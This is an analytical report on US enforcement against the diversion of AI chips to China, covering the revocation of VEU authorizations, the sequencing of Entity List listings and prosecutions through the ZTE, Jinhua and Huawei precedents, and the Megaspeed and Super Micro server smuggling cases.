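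On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would remove three plants from the program. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) lists them as Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). SK Hynix had acquired the Dalian plant from Intel, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, so the revocations affected two companies. BIS published the rule on September 2, and it took effect 120 days later, on December 31.

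TSMC was not part of that announcement, but within days it said the U.S. government had told it that its Nanjing plant would lose the status on the same date, Fortune (2025) reported. The plant uses 16-nanometer and older processes, well behind those used for AI processors, and brought in only about 2.4 percent of the company's revenue in 2024, according to heise online's *Fab in China*. TSMC had already warned investors that the government could revoke the exemption at any time.

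The rule gives no reason for the removals beyond the committee's decision. BIS explained them in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), which called the program a "Biden-era loophole" and said that no U.S.-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. Kessler, the head of BIS, spoke of loopholes that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

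In the press release, BIS also said it intended to grant licenses for the plants to keep running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. The limit on growth matters more than the argument about fairness. American companies would not gain much from making Samsung's suppliers apply for licenses, but the limit would gradually make the Chinese plants less competitive and give their owners a reason to invest elsewhere.

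BIS estimated that the removals would lead to 1,000 more license applications a year and 495 hours of extra work, or about half an hour per application. That covers little more than filling in the form. A supplier would also have to wait for an answer, and a factory that runs around the clock cannot easily wait months for a spare part.

### From permanent status to annual licenses

The flood of applications may never have come. On December 30, 2025, a day before the status ended, Reuters reported that the government had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses to bring equipment to their Chinese plants in 2026 (*US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, The Star, 2025). TSMC soon confirmed that it had one too. According to a company statement quoted in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025), its license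 lets suppliers ship controlled items to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses", which was the main benefit of VEU status.

The annual licenses are still less generous. SK Hynix's license limits quantities and excludes equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). The license also expires every December. A company could plan on keeping VEU status unless the committee acted, but an annual license lapses unless Washington renews it, which gives the government bargaining power every year.

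In 2026, SK Hynix wanted to put American equipment in an empty cleanroom at its Dalian plant and use the plant's revenue to help pay for two memory chip factories in Marcy, New York, which would cost about $45 billion. The company regarded the cleanroom as part of the existing plant, but U.S. officials saw equipping it as a possible expansion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported in early November that U.S. officials were holding up the licenses.

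Executives from Solidigm, the SK Hynix subsidiary behind the New York project, had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, according to Reuters reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美国对华限制反伤450亿美元本土投资，SK海力士纽约建厂计划遇阻* (2026). Kessler still opposed letting in equipment for upgrades or expansion. The company also needed the Treasury to exempt the purchase from its limits on investment in China, and the Treasury said it would wait for Commerce to act.

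Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December. The dispute over licenses and a weakening market for flash memory both contributed to the decision, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). The extra licenses for Dalian had still not been granted on December 4.

Those licenses are separate from the one Dalian needs to keep running in 2027. SK Hynix and the Commerce Department were negotiating that one in November, 凤凰网 reported. No 2027 license for any former VEU plant had become public by early December 2026, but the 2026 licenses arrived at the last minute, so the lack of news is not necessarily a bad sign for the companies.

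The limit on upgrades may be looser in practice than BIS's announcement suggested. In August 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were spending more on equipment at their Chinese flash memory plants and upgrading existing production lines (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). The licenses may allow some improvements, or the companies may be buying tools that need no U.S. license.

### Has BIS ever revoked the status over diversion?

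BIS did not publicly accuse Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC of diverting anything. If it had secretly suspected them, it probably would not have let suppliers keep shipping without licenses for four months, or promised in advance to license the equipment the plants needed to keep operating.

The goods were also different from those in the smuggling cases. A lithography or etching machine can be as big as a bus and usually needs the manufacturer's engineers to install and maintain it. A server full of AI chips fits on a pallet, and any competent data center technician can switch it on. Revoking VEU status for a memory chip plant in Xi'an or Dalian does not stop a reseller in Kuala Lumpur from sending Nvidia servers to Shenzhen.

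A set of revocations in December 2024 looks more like part of an enforcement campaign. BIS removed three companies from the program and added 140 parties to the Entity List, according to the lawyers Friedman and O'Casey (2024) in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. A companion BIS rule says that both changes were made in a single rule, which shows that the committee can use the two tools together. But the package targeted China's ability to make advanced chips and was not a response to smuggled AI chips.

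The committee has not revoked VEU status because the holder diverted goods in any publicly known case. BIS may never have published the reasons for some older removals, so such a case is possible. But no public example shows that revocation works against chip smuggling.

### How withdrawal could work against a leaking data center

Suppose a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, got Data Center VEU status and used it to buy 20,000 advanced chips. Suppose an employee then sold 1,000 of them to a buyer in China and put empty server cases in the racks. Unlike the chip plants, this company would be a natural candidate for revocation.

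The data center's report for the first half of the year is due on July 15, so chips that arrived and disappeared in January could go unmentioned for six months. Even then, U.S. officials would be relying on the company's own account. The dummy servers alleged in the New York case suggest that U.S. officials would need to check serial numbers or see the machines running.

After officials confirmed the loss, the committee could suspend the status for that site or revoke it for the whole company, effective immediately. BIS could also send suppliers an is-informed letter to stop deliveries while the committee decided. A delay like the one in 2025 would be a mistake, because the company could use it to order more chips.

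The company's suppliers would then need a license for every new shipment of controlled chips, which BIS could refuse to grant. The company could keep running the 19,000 chips it still had, and the missing 1,000 would still be in China. The committee would have to put the company on the Entity List to cut it off from ordinary goods as well.

Losing the status could still be very expensive for an honest owner. A data center has to replace failed parts and buy new generations of chips to keep its customers, and its lenders may have counted on both. The owner would therefore have good reason to watch its employees and tenants. The threat of revocation would be much weaker against an owner who planned to sell the chips and close the business, because that owner would need no more shipments.

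Prosecutors could benefit even if the revocation did little by itself. A data center that hid missing chips would have had to put false figures in a signed report to the government. That would make it hard for its managers to claim later that they did not know the chips were gone or thought nobody cared where the chips went.

### Why a smuggling front would not hold the status

A front company needs to be quick to set up and easy to abandon, but the VEU application favors companies with a real facility, a record of following export rules and managers prepared for inspections. Hao Global, the company with the vacant office suite in the Texas case, would have risked exposure by applying, because a committee that includes the Defense Department would have examined its business.

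It also didn't need to, because its owner claimed that the first customer was in the United States, and a domestic sale needs no export license. A front company in Malaysia or Thailand would now need a license, but a false application for one shipment is still easier to prepare than a request for standing approval, which brings reports and inspections afterward.

A network could still profit from the program by bribing someone at an approved data center. Revocation might then cut off that source of chips, but it would punish the data center and leave the network free to find another seller.

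## In what order are the tools used, and why does the order matter?

Withdrawing VEU status does little against smugglers, and OFAC is not known to have sanctioned anyone for diverting AI chips. In most chip cases, the main timing decision is therefore whether BIS should put a company on the Entity List before or after prosecutors announce charges. An early listing makes the company's next order harder to fill but alerts everyone in the network to the government's interest, while a later one gives the network more time to keep buying.

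### Three possible sequences

Prosecutors can file sealed charges first, while BIS delays its listing until agents have made arrests. BIS can instead list the company as soon as it has enough evidence and let any criminal case follow. Or the agencies can prepare in private and act on the same day.

| | Charges first, under seal | Listing first | Everything on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Best chance, because suspects may still travel | Worst chance, because suspects abroad can stay home | Good chance, if agents know where the suspects will be |
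| Evidence | Agents can keep watching and collecting | Suspects have a reason to delete messages | Agents can collect until that day, then search |
| Leakage of chips | Continues unless agents quietly stop shipments | Falls soonest, until the network finds a new front | Continues until the last agency is ready |
| Warning to suppliers | None until the charges are public | Immediate | Clear, but late |
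| Money and other assets | Agents can seize U.S. accounts at the time of arrest | Owners can move their money, because a listing freezes nothing | Seizures or an OFAC freeze can come without warning |

Under the one-day approach, which looks best in the table, every agency has to wait for the slowest. If BIS has a listing ready in March and the grand jury does not vote until September, the front company can order chips for six more months. More people also have to keep the secret, since officials in at least four departments will see the proposal to list the company. OFAC and the Justice Department acted on the same day in April 2025 against suppliers of parts for Iranian drones, but OFAC, unlike BIS, does not need a committee vote.

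Agents can limit the damage from either kind of delay. While charges are under seal, BIS can stop a supplier's sales with an is-informed letter, or agents can quietly remove the chips, as they did in New Jersey during Operation Gatekeeper. Before a listing, they can require an American email provider to keep a copy of a suspect's account for 90 days, and then extend the request. (That does not help with messages on a phone in Shenzhen.)

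The cases against ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and Huawei are the best-known precedents for the order of enforcement steps. None involved AI chips, and all three companies had far more to lose than a typical front company.

### ZTE: listing first

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, shipped about $32 million worth of American goods to Iran without licenses between January 2010 and January 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. ZTE knew about the investigation long before BIS added it to the Entity List. Reuters reported on the Iranian business in March 2012, and ZTE paused its shipments. That summer, it asked the employees involved to sign nondisclosure agreements.

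In 2014 ZTE began shipping American equipment to Iran again, through a new shell company. It also deceived its outside lawyers, who kept telling the government that the trade had stopped. A team of about 13 people removed the new sales from the company's databases, and an automatic function deleted the team's emails every night. The government could no longer investigate in secret, yet American suppliers could still sell to ZTE as before.

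The public steps came later:

- **March 8, 2016:** BIS put ZTE and three related companies on the Entity List.
- **March 24, 2016:** BIS temporarily lifted the restrictions on ZTE and one subsidiary, ZTE Kangxun.
- **March 7, 2017:** The government announced that ZTE would plead guilty and pay $892 million to the Justice Department, BIS and OFAC, with another $300 million suspended.
- **March 29, 2017:** BIS took ZTE and ZTE Kangxun off the list and added ZTE's former chief executive, Shi Lirong.
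- **April 15, 2018:** BIS activated a denial order, which cut ZTE off from American goods for seven years.
- **June 8, 2018:** ZTE agreed to a new settlement, under which it paid $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow.
- **July 13, 2018:** BIS ended the denial order.

BIS could list ZTE in 2016 without a conviction because it had two internal ZTE documents, which it published (Iran Watch, *Documents Pertaining to the Addition of ZTE Corporation and Related Entities*, 2016). One set out a plan to use "detached" companies to send controlled goods to Iran.

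The full restrictions lasted only 16 days, but U.S. authorities believed the supply cutoff brought ZTE to the negotiating table, according to Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*. Without parts such as Qualcomm's phone processors, the company could have risked bankruptcy within months. The Bureau of Industry and Security then made temporary relief renewable only while ZTE kept its promises and cooperated, according to the bureau's *Temporary General License* (2016), and extended the relief four times before the settlement.

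ZTE's cooperation was partly false. It made false statements to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about disciplining 39 employees in a letter dated November 30, 2016, while it still depended on that temporary relief, and again in July 2017, according to BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). ZTE admitted this in March 2018, a month after BIS had asked it for more information under the 2017 settlement. BIS could respond quickly because that settlement already contained a suspended denial order.

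Listing ZTE first led to a guilty plea and large penalties, but no ZTE executive is known to have gone to prison over the exports. The approach also relied on ZTE needing American parts to stay in business. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that rents an office has no factory to keep running, so its owner would be more likely to close the business than to negotiate.

### Fujian Jinhua: a sealed charge and a quick listing

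In the Fujian Jinhua case, the indictment came before the Entity List listing but became public after it. A grand jury in San Francisco indicted the company, a Chinese state-owned maker of memory chips, on September 27, 2018. The listing took effect on October 30, and prosecutors announced the unsealed indictment on November 1. In the Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, And Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018), they accused Jinhua, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and three people from Taiwan of conspiring to steal trade secrets from the American company Micron. The government also filed a civil suit on November 1 to keep products made with the secrets out of the United States.

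The 35 days under seal gave the agencies time to finish the listing and the civil suit, and let BIS cut off the company before it knew about the charges. Prosecutors were probably not keeping the indictment secret to catch someone at an airport, because the court summoned the defendants to appear on November 19.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the listing without mentioning the indictment. The End-User Review Committee found a "significant risk" that Jinhua would become involved in activities harmful to national security, according to BIS's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018). The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) explained that Jinhua had nearly finished a large plant, whose output threatened American suppliers of memory chips for military systems.

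The listing was very effective because it came while Jinhua still needed American machines and the engineers who install them. The equipment makers soon withdrew their staff, and UMC suspended its work for Jinhua.

The criminal case went less well. UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 and paid $60 million, but Jinhua went to trial, and Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it in February 2024. She ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data (South China Morning Post, *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*). By then Jinhua had been on the Entity List for more than five years (Caixin Global, *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in US Criminal Trade Secrets Case*, 2024).

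The acquittal did not end the listing, and Jinhua still appears to be on the list. The committee had listed the company because of future risk, so it could keep it there even after a judge found it not guilty of the past conduct. That is lawful but hard on the company, which still needs a unanimous vote to get off the list.

If BIS had waited for a conviction, it would never have listed Jinhua. Prosecutors had even less success against the Pangang Group companies, the first Chinese state-owned defendants under the Economic Espionage Act. Their trial began on July 7, 2026, after about 15 years of litigation, and the government dropped the case for good a week later without explaining why, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. BIS can reasonably delay a listing if an arrest might happen soon, but waiting for a verdict against a Chinese company makes little sense.

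### Huawei: an arrest first

Prosecutors in Brooklyn obtained a sealed indictment and an arrest warrant for Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, on August 22, 2018. They accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. According to prosecutors, Huawei's executives had avoided the United States since learning of an investigation in 2017. Canadian police arrested Meng on December 1, 2018, as she changed planes in Vancouver.

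The Justice Department unsealed a 13-count indictment of Huawei, Meng and two related companies on January 28, 2019. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on May 16, citing the charges as grounds. The listing came nearly nine months after the sealed indictment.

This sequence made the arrest possible. If BIS had listed Huawei in August 2018, or prosecutors had announced the charges then, Meng would have had good reason to stay in China. The indictment also gave the committee a public basis for its decision, so BIS did not have to reveal other evidence.

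However, Huawei kept buying American parts for more than five months after Meng's arrest, and it reportedly stockpiled them. A company that is publicly indicted knows that a listing may follow, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been careful to give ZTE no such warning, according to *Additions to the Entity List* (2016). Once Meng was in custody, BIS no longer needed to delay the listing to protect her arrest, and it could have listed Huawei in December.

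The arrest achieved less than prosecutors had hoped. China detained two Canadians days later, and Meng fought extradition for nearly three years. She returned home in September 2021 under a deal in which she accepted a statement of facts but did not plead guilty, and prosecutors later dropped the charges against her. In July 2025, more than six years after the case against Huawei became public, a judge refused to dismiss most of it.

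### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The agencies can agree on an order of steps only if they know about each other's cases. The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023, partly for that purpose. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* that the strike force would combine the two departments' expertise with current intelligence and data analysis. Its local teams bring federal prosecutors together with agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Treasury and Defense agencies also take part, according to the New York Law Journal's *In the 'Strike Zone'*.

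Besides bringing prosecutions, the strike force's agencies issued denial orders against 29 businesses early on, and Monaco said the group's work had also led to additions to the Entity List and the SDN List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement Strike Force Expands*.

But the Strike Force cannot order a listing, and the End-User Review Committee can reject even a well-prepared case from it. In February 2024, the Strike Force's leaders were the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division and the head of export enforcement at BIS, according to the Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit*. The committee's chair works in a different part of BIS, Export Administration, and the other members vote for their own departments.

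The Strike Force's present status is unclear. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded a separate task force that pursued the assets of Russian oligarchs, but she did not disband the Strike Force. The New York Law Journal article, published about two and a half years after the launch, predicted that the Trump administration would keep pursuing export control cases. By late 2026 the group was at least less prominent. Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) did not mention it in a joint statement on November 17 about their record against chip smugglers. The local teams may still be working together under that name or another.

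### When prosecutors ask BIS to wait

Prosecutors can ask BIS to delay a listing if they fear it will jeopardize an arrest. No statute requires BIS to agree, and the public rarely hears about such requests. A delay is probably easiest to arrange within BIS, because its own special agents are often working on the criminal case and also want the arrest. The other departments on the committee that votes on listings are harder to control. If the Defense Department proposes a listing, it can insist on a vote within 30 days, so prosecutors may have to persuade several departments to wait.

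The government will probably never recover chips that reach China while BIS waits to list a company. The usual argument for waiting is that BIS can list the company at any time, while a suspect may pass through Singapore only once. An open-ended request to wait is especially risky because the network keeps buying even if the suspect never travels. A fixed end date, after which BIS lists the company unless prosecutors can show progress, would prevent an indefinite delay.

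Prosecutors probably have more influence once they lead a case, as they have led the Megaspeed investigation since an end-use check in June 2025.

The law allows the government to pursue both a civil case and a criminal one. The leading decision is *United States v. Kordel* (1970), which began when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went to court to seize mislabeled health products. While the agency was considering criminal charges, it sent the company written questions. An executive answered them, and prosecutors later won convictions against him and the company's president.

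The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the executive could have refused to answer on the ground that he might incriminate himself, but did not. The Court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the government had brought the civil case only to gather evidence for the prosecution, or had not told the defendant that it was considering criminal charges.

Lower courts have mostly been lenient with the government since then. In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), a federal appeals court on the West Coast let prosecutors use evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), even though the SEC had not told the suspects about the criminal investigation. The SEC had not lied to them, and it had given them a standard form warning that it might share their answers. In *United States v. Scrushy* (2005), however, a judge in Alabama threw out testimony because prosecutors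 had secretly influenced how the SEC took it.

Suppose BIS officials visit a reseller in Penang and ask the manager where 500 servers are. BIS needs the answer for its own decisions about licenses and listings, so it can normally share it with prosecutors. Sharing it would be much harder to justify if prosecutors had written the questions and BIS had assured the manager that no criminal case existed.

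Working closely with BIS creates another problem for prosecutors. If a court considers BIS part of the prosecution team, prosecutors must search its files for evidence that could help the defense. They could then have to give the defendant's lawyers a memo in which a committee member doubted that the servers had left Malaysia.

### What prosecutors may not share

BIS can usually share information with prosecutors easily, but grand jury secrecy restricts what prosecutors can share with BIS. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 6(e) bars prosecutors and the agents who help them from revealing matters that occurred before the grand jury unless an exception applies.

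Under Rule 6(e)(3), prosecutors may share grand jury material with government personnel who help them enforce criminal law, but those personnel may use it only for that purpose. A BIS agent might therefore learn from a witness's testimony who really owns a front company but be unable to include it in a proposal to the End-User Review Committee, which might then vote without the government's best evidence.

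Prosecutors can ask a judge to allow wider disclosure of grand jury material for a court proceeding or to prepare for one. In *United States v. Baggot* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a civil tax audit did not qualify, because the IRS could complete it without going to court. An Entity List decision looks even less like a court proceeding, since judges have very little power to review it.

The intelligence exception is more promising. Prosecutors may give national security officials grand jury material that involves foreign intelligence or counterintelligence if they file a sealed notice with the court. Evidence that a Chinese military laboratory was receiving Nvidia servers might well qualify. A reseller's bank statements would less clearly qualify if the final user were an ordinary internet company.

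BIS can use information that the secrecy rule does not cover, such as shipping records it collected itself, the results of an end-use check, or documents a supplier handed over voluntarily. Courts disagree about whether the rule covers some business records that a grand jury obtained by subpoena, so careful agencies keep a separate file for the listing and record where each document came from.

Grand jury secrecy affects when BIS can add a company to the Entity List. BIS can act early if it has good evidence of its own, as it did with ZTE. If the important evidence came through the grand jury, BIS may have to wait until prosecutors unseal the indictment and then cite the public charges, as it did with Huawei.

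### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic can show how long a listing is worth delaying for an arrest. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a network diverts 1,000 chips a month and would otherwise continue for 24 months. A listing would cut the flow to 400 chips a month, because some suppliers would stop selling and the network would have to work through new fronts. If BIS lists the company today, agents have a 10 percent chance of arresting the organizer. If BIS waits in secret until the agents are ready, the chance is 40 percent. Assume that any arrest happens on the day of the listing and ends the network.

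If BIS lists today, the expected loss is 400 × 24 × 0.9, or 8,640 chips. If it waits three months, the network first diverts 3,000 chips, and the expected loss over the remaining 21 months is 400 × 21 × 0.6, or 5,040. The total is 8,040, which is 600 fewer than listing today. But waiting six months brings the total to 10,320, or 1,680 more than listing today.

The decision flips at about 3.8 months. In general, the longest wait worth making is

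d = (p₁ − p₀) × g × T ÷ [f − (1 − p₁) × g]

where f is the monthly flow of chips before the listing and g the flow after it. T is the number of months the network would otherwise last, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an arrest without and with the wait.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one number from the starting case.

| Invented assumption | Longest wait worth making |
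|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.8 months |
| Waiting raises the chance of an arrest to only 20 percent | 1.4 months |
| A listing would cut the flow to 100 chips a month | 0.8 months |
| A listing would cut the flow only to 900 chips a month | 14.1 months |
| Waiting lets agents map more of the network, so the later listing cuts the flow to 200 | 6.5 months |
| Is-informed letters quietly cut the flow to 600 during the wait | 8.0 months |

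In this example, how long BIS should delay a listing to get an arrest depends most on how well the listing would work. BIS should hardly wait at all if the listing would nearly stop the network, but an arrest is worth waiting more than a year for if the network can replace its front company almost at once, because the listing would then achieve little. People who think the Entity List is easy to evade should therefore be more willing to delay a listing to get an arrest.

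The size of the network makes no difference here. If it moved 10,000 chips a month instead of 1,000, each month of delay would let ten times as many chips through, but an arrest would also stop ten times as many.

The example leaves out the risk of a leak. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that the network learns of the investigation without the government noticing, waiting three months becomes slightly worse than listing today. The example also assumes that nobody replaces the organizer, but a deputy might take over within weeks. And it treats a chip diverted this month as no worse than one diverted two years from now, although newer chips will have overtaken today's by then. A proper estimate would also count the smugglers whom a public arrest might deter, and the honest suppliers who might sell to the front company because nobody had warned them.

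Officials would have to guess most of these numbers, and their jobs might affect their guesses. A prosecutor who has spent two years on a case may be too hopeful about the arrest, while a BIS official may overrate what a listing can do.

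## What happened in the Megaspeed case?

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, in 2024. BIS agents inspected the company openly in June 2025, which gave up the advantage of surprise, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List until 17 months later, on November 23, 2026. Prosecutors did not publicly tie Megaspeed to smuggling until December 8.

The reasons for the delay became a public dispute in November 2026, after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, admitted an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who had run Megaspeed. U.S. officials suspect she is a Chinese intelligence asset, according to *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026). China has called the spying claims smears. The affair explains the publicity, but neither the charges nor BIS's stated reason for the listing concerns it.

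### Why Megaspeed could buy the chips

Megaspeed grew out of the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese video game company. Bot Mutiny reports that BIS still gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that a New York Times investigation had found Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. Megaspeed allegedly either made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China.

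The difference between those two allegations mattered because renting out the chips remotely was generally legal until November 2026, but sending them to China without a license was illegal.

Ownership also mattered because the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad would have applied if 7Road had still owned Megaspeed. But CNA describes Alice Huang as the controlling shareholder, and a Singapore company is not headquartered in China just because a Chinese citizen controls it.

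Investigators therefore could not build a case only on Chinese customers or a Chinese owner. They needed evidence that the servers had left, that someone had lied to get them, or that the real parent company was in China.

### The inquiry and the inspection

Commerce and the Department of Justice gave the official chronology in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring of sensitive chip sales turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The departments did not disclose what the agents found.

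Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that U.S. authorities had asked the company for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed at least five months after that request. A records request should prompt a supplier to look more closely at a customer, though it does not prove that the customer did anything wrong.

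Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes, according to Fortune's coverage of his Senate testimony. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) refers to that coverage. A supplier cannot confirm that a server is in a box that nobody will open, though there can be innocent reasons to keep new servers sealed, such as waiting for a data center to be finished.

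Four months later, when the New York Times published its investigation in October 2025, Nvidia publicly denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China and defended it as a legitimate business, Tom's Hardware reported. The denial may have been accurate, since a company with no Chinese owner can still fail an inspection, but Nvidia did not mention that it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

That month, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Commerce asking it to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and ties to U.S. chip companies. Commerce had opened its inquiry the year before, and the Justice Department may already have been in charge of it by the time Cotton wrote.

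### How the case moved to the Justice Department

On November 9, 2026, the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Commerce had stopped its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the report.

According to that account, Teter told the BIS agents by email in August 2025 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official who spoke to the Times, Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the rules. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

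The more damaging reading of these events is that Nvidia used its access to a political appointee to get the investigation stopped. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe the Times report in roughly those terms, writing that Kessler abruptly stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened. The other reading is that the agents rebuffed Nvidia and concern about the contact helped move the case to a department with the power to bring charges, which would mean Nvidia's email made matters worse for Megaspeed.

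The details favor the second reading. The agents turned down the meeting, Kessler's reported reply supported them, and prosecutors made the request to pause. But the account of Kessler's reply comes from an official in his own department. The emails would show how he worded it and whether he had given Nvidia permission.

Lawyers for a company that has received a records request often speak to investigators, so the contact alone was not improper. Teter's mention of the agents' boss was more troubling, because agents who read that Kessler had approved the approach could reasonably have wondered whether he wanted them to go easy on Nvidia. Megaspeed's lawyers could also argue at trial that Commerce had protected the American seller and blamed the foreign buyer.

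The date of the takeover would help settle the question, but Commerce and Justice said only that Justice took the lead "following" the June inspection. Teter's August email could have been the cause if Justice took over in the autumn, but not if it did so in July. The unnamed officials place the pause later in 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), and the departments have not contradicted them.

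A Commerce spokesperson said that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and acted "strictly by the book". The Justice Department at first declined to comment on a continuing investigation. Eight days after the Times report, the two departments issued the statement together, saying it would correct inaccurate information. They did not mention Teter's email or say which reports they considered inaccurate.

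Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

### Singapore's own investigation

Singapore was also investigating. Its officers had taken part in the June 2025 inspection, and at some point its authorities detained Alice Huang. Oreskovic reported that Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he continued the relationship after learning of her detention.

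In September 2025, Singapore asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker, which cites the Washington Post. The complaint is awkward for Washington because U.S. officials often urge transit countries to do more about smuggling.

Singapore had good reason to want American evidence. It does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have treated diversion as fraud. In February 2025 they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. To prove such fraud, prosecutors have to show what the buyer told the seller. U.S. investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, so they probably held some of the documents Singapore wanted.

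American prosecutors may have had legal reasons to withhold evidence. They could not freely share grand jury material, and they may have wanted to keep witnesses' accounts out of a second case until they had brought their own. Neither concern would have prevented them from sharing ordinary shipping records.

### The New York server case

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun over servers made by Super Micro. The prosecutors did not publicly mention Megaspeed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company. Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker and "fixer".

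Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which they call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. The server maker shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders past the server maker's compliance staff, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents that named Company-1 as the end user.

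Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they have not alleged that all of the servers did. The AI Diffusion Rule's license requirements were due to apply from May 15, so the defendants may have been hurrying to ship before then. BIS was also asking Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that May.

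The defendants allegedly covered up the diversion by placing thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, where Company-1 claimed to store the real ones. The server maker audited one warehouse in August 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes before a later inspection by the Commerce Department.

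Commerce was therefore still inspecting part of the suspected network at some point after August 2025, whatever had happened to its Megaspeed inquiry. BIS also helped investigate the New York case. Both facts weaken the claim that Commerce dropped the matter, although BIS may not have known at the time that Company-1's orders were connected to Megaspeed.

Agents arrested Liaw and Sun on the day the indictment became public. Chang remained at large.

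### The fight over the Entity List

The committee that decides on listings is separate from the agents who investigate, so the pause in Commerce's investigation does not explain why BIS waited to list Megaspeed. Sources told Curi and Caputo that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his advisers to act since the fall of 2025. When officials raised Megaspeed at meetings of deputies, Kessler reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary."

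On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list. Lutnick reportedly replied that he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson called the account false and said the two men "had no such conversation". Bessent would not discuss what happened in the room.

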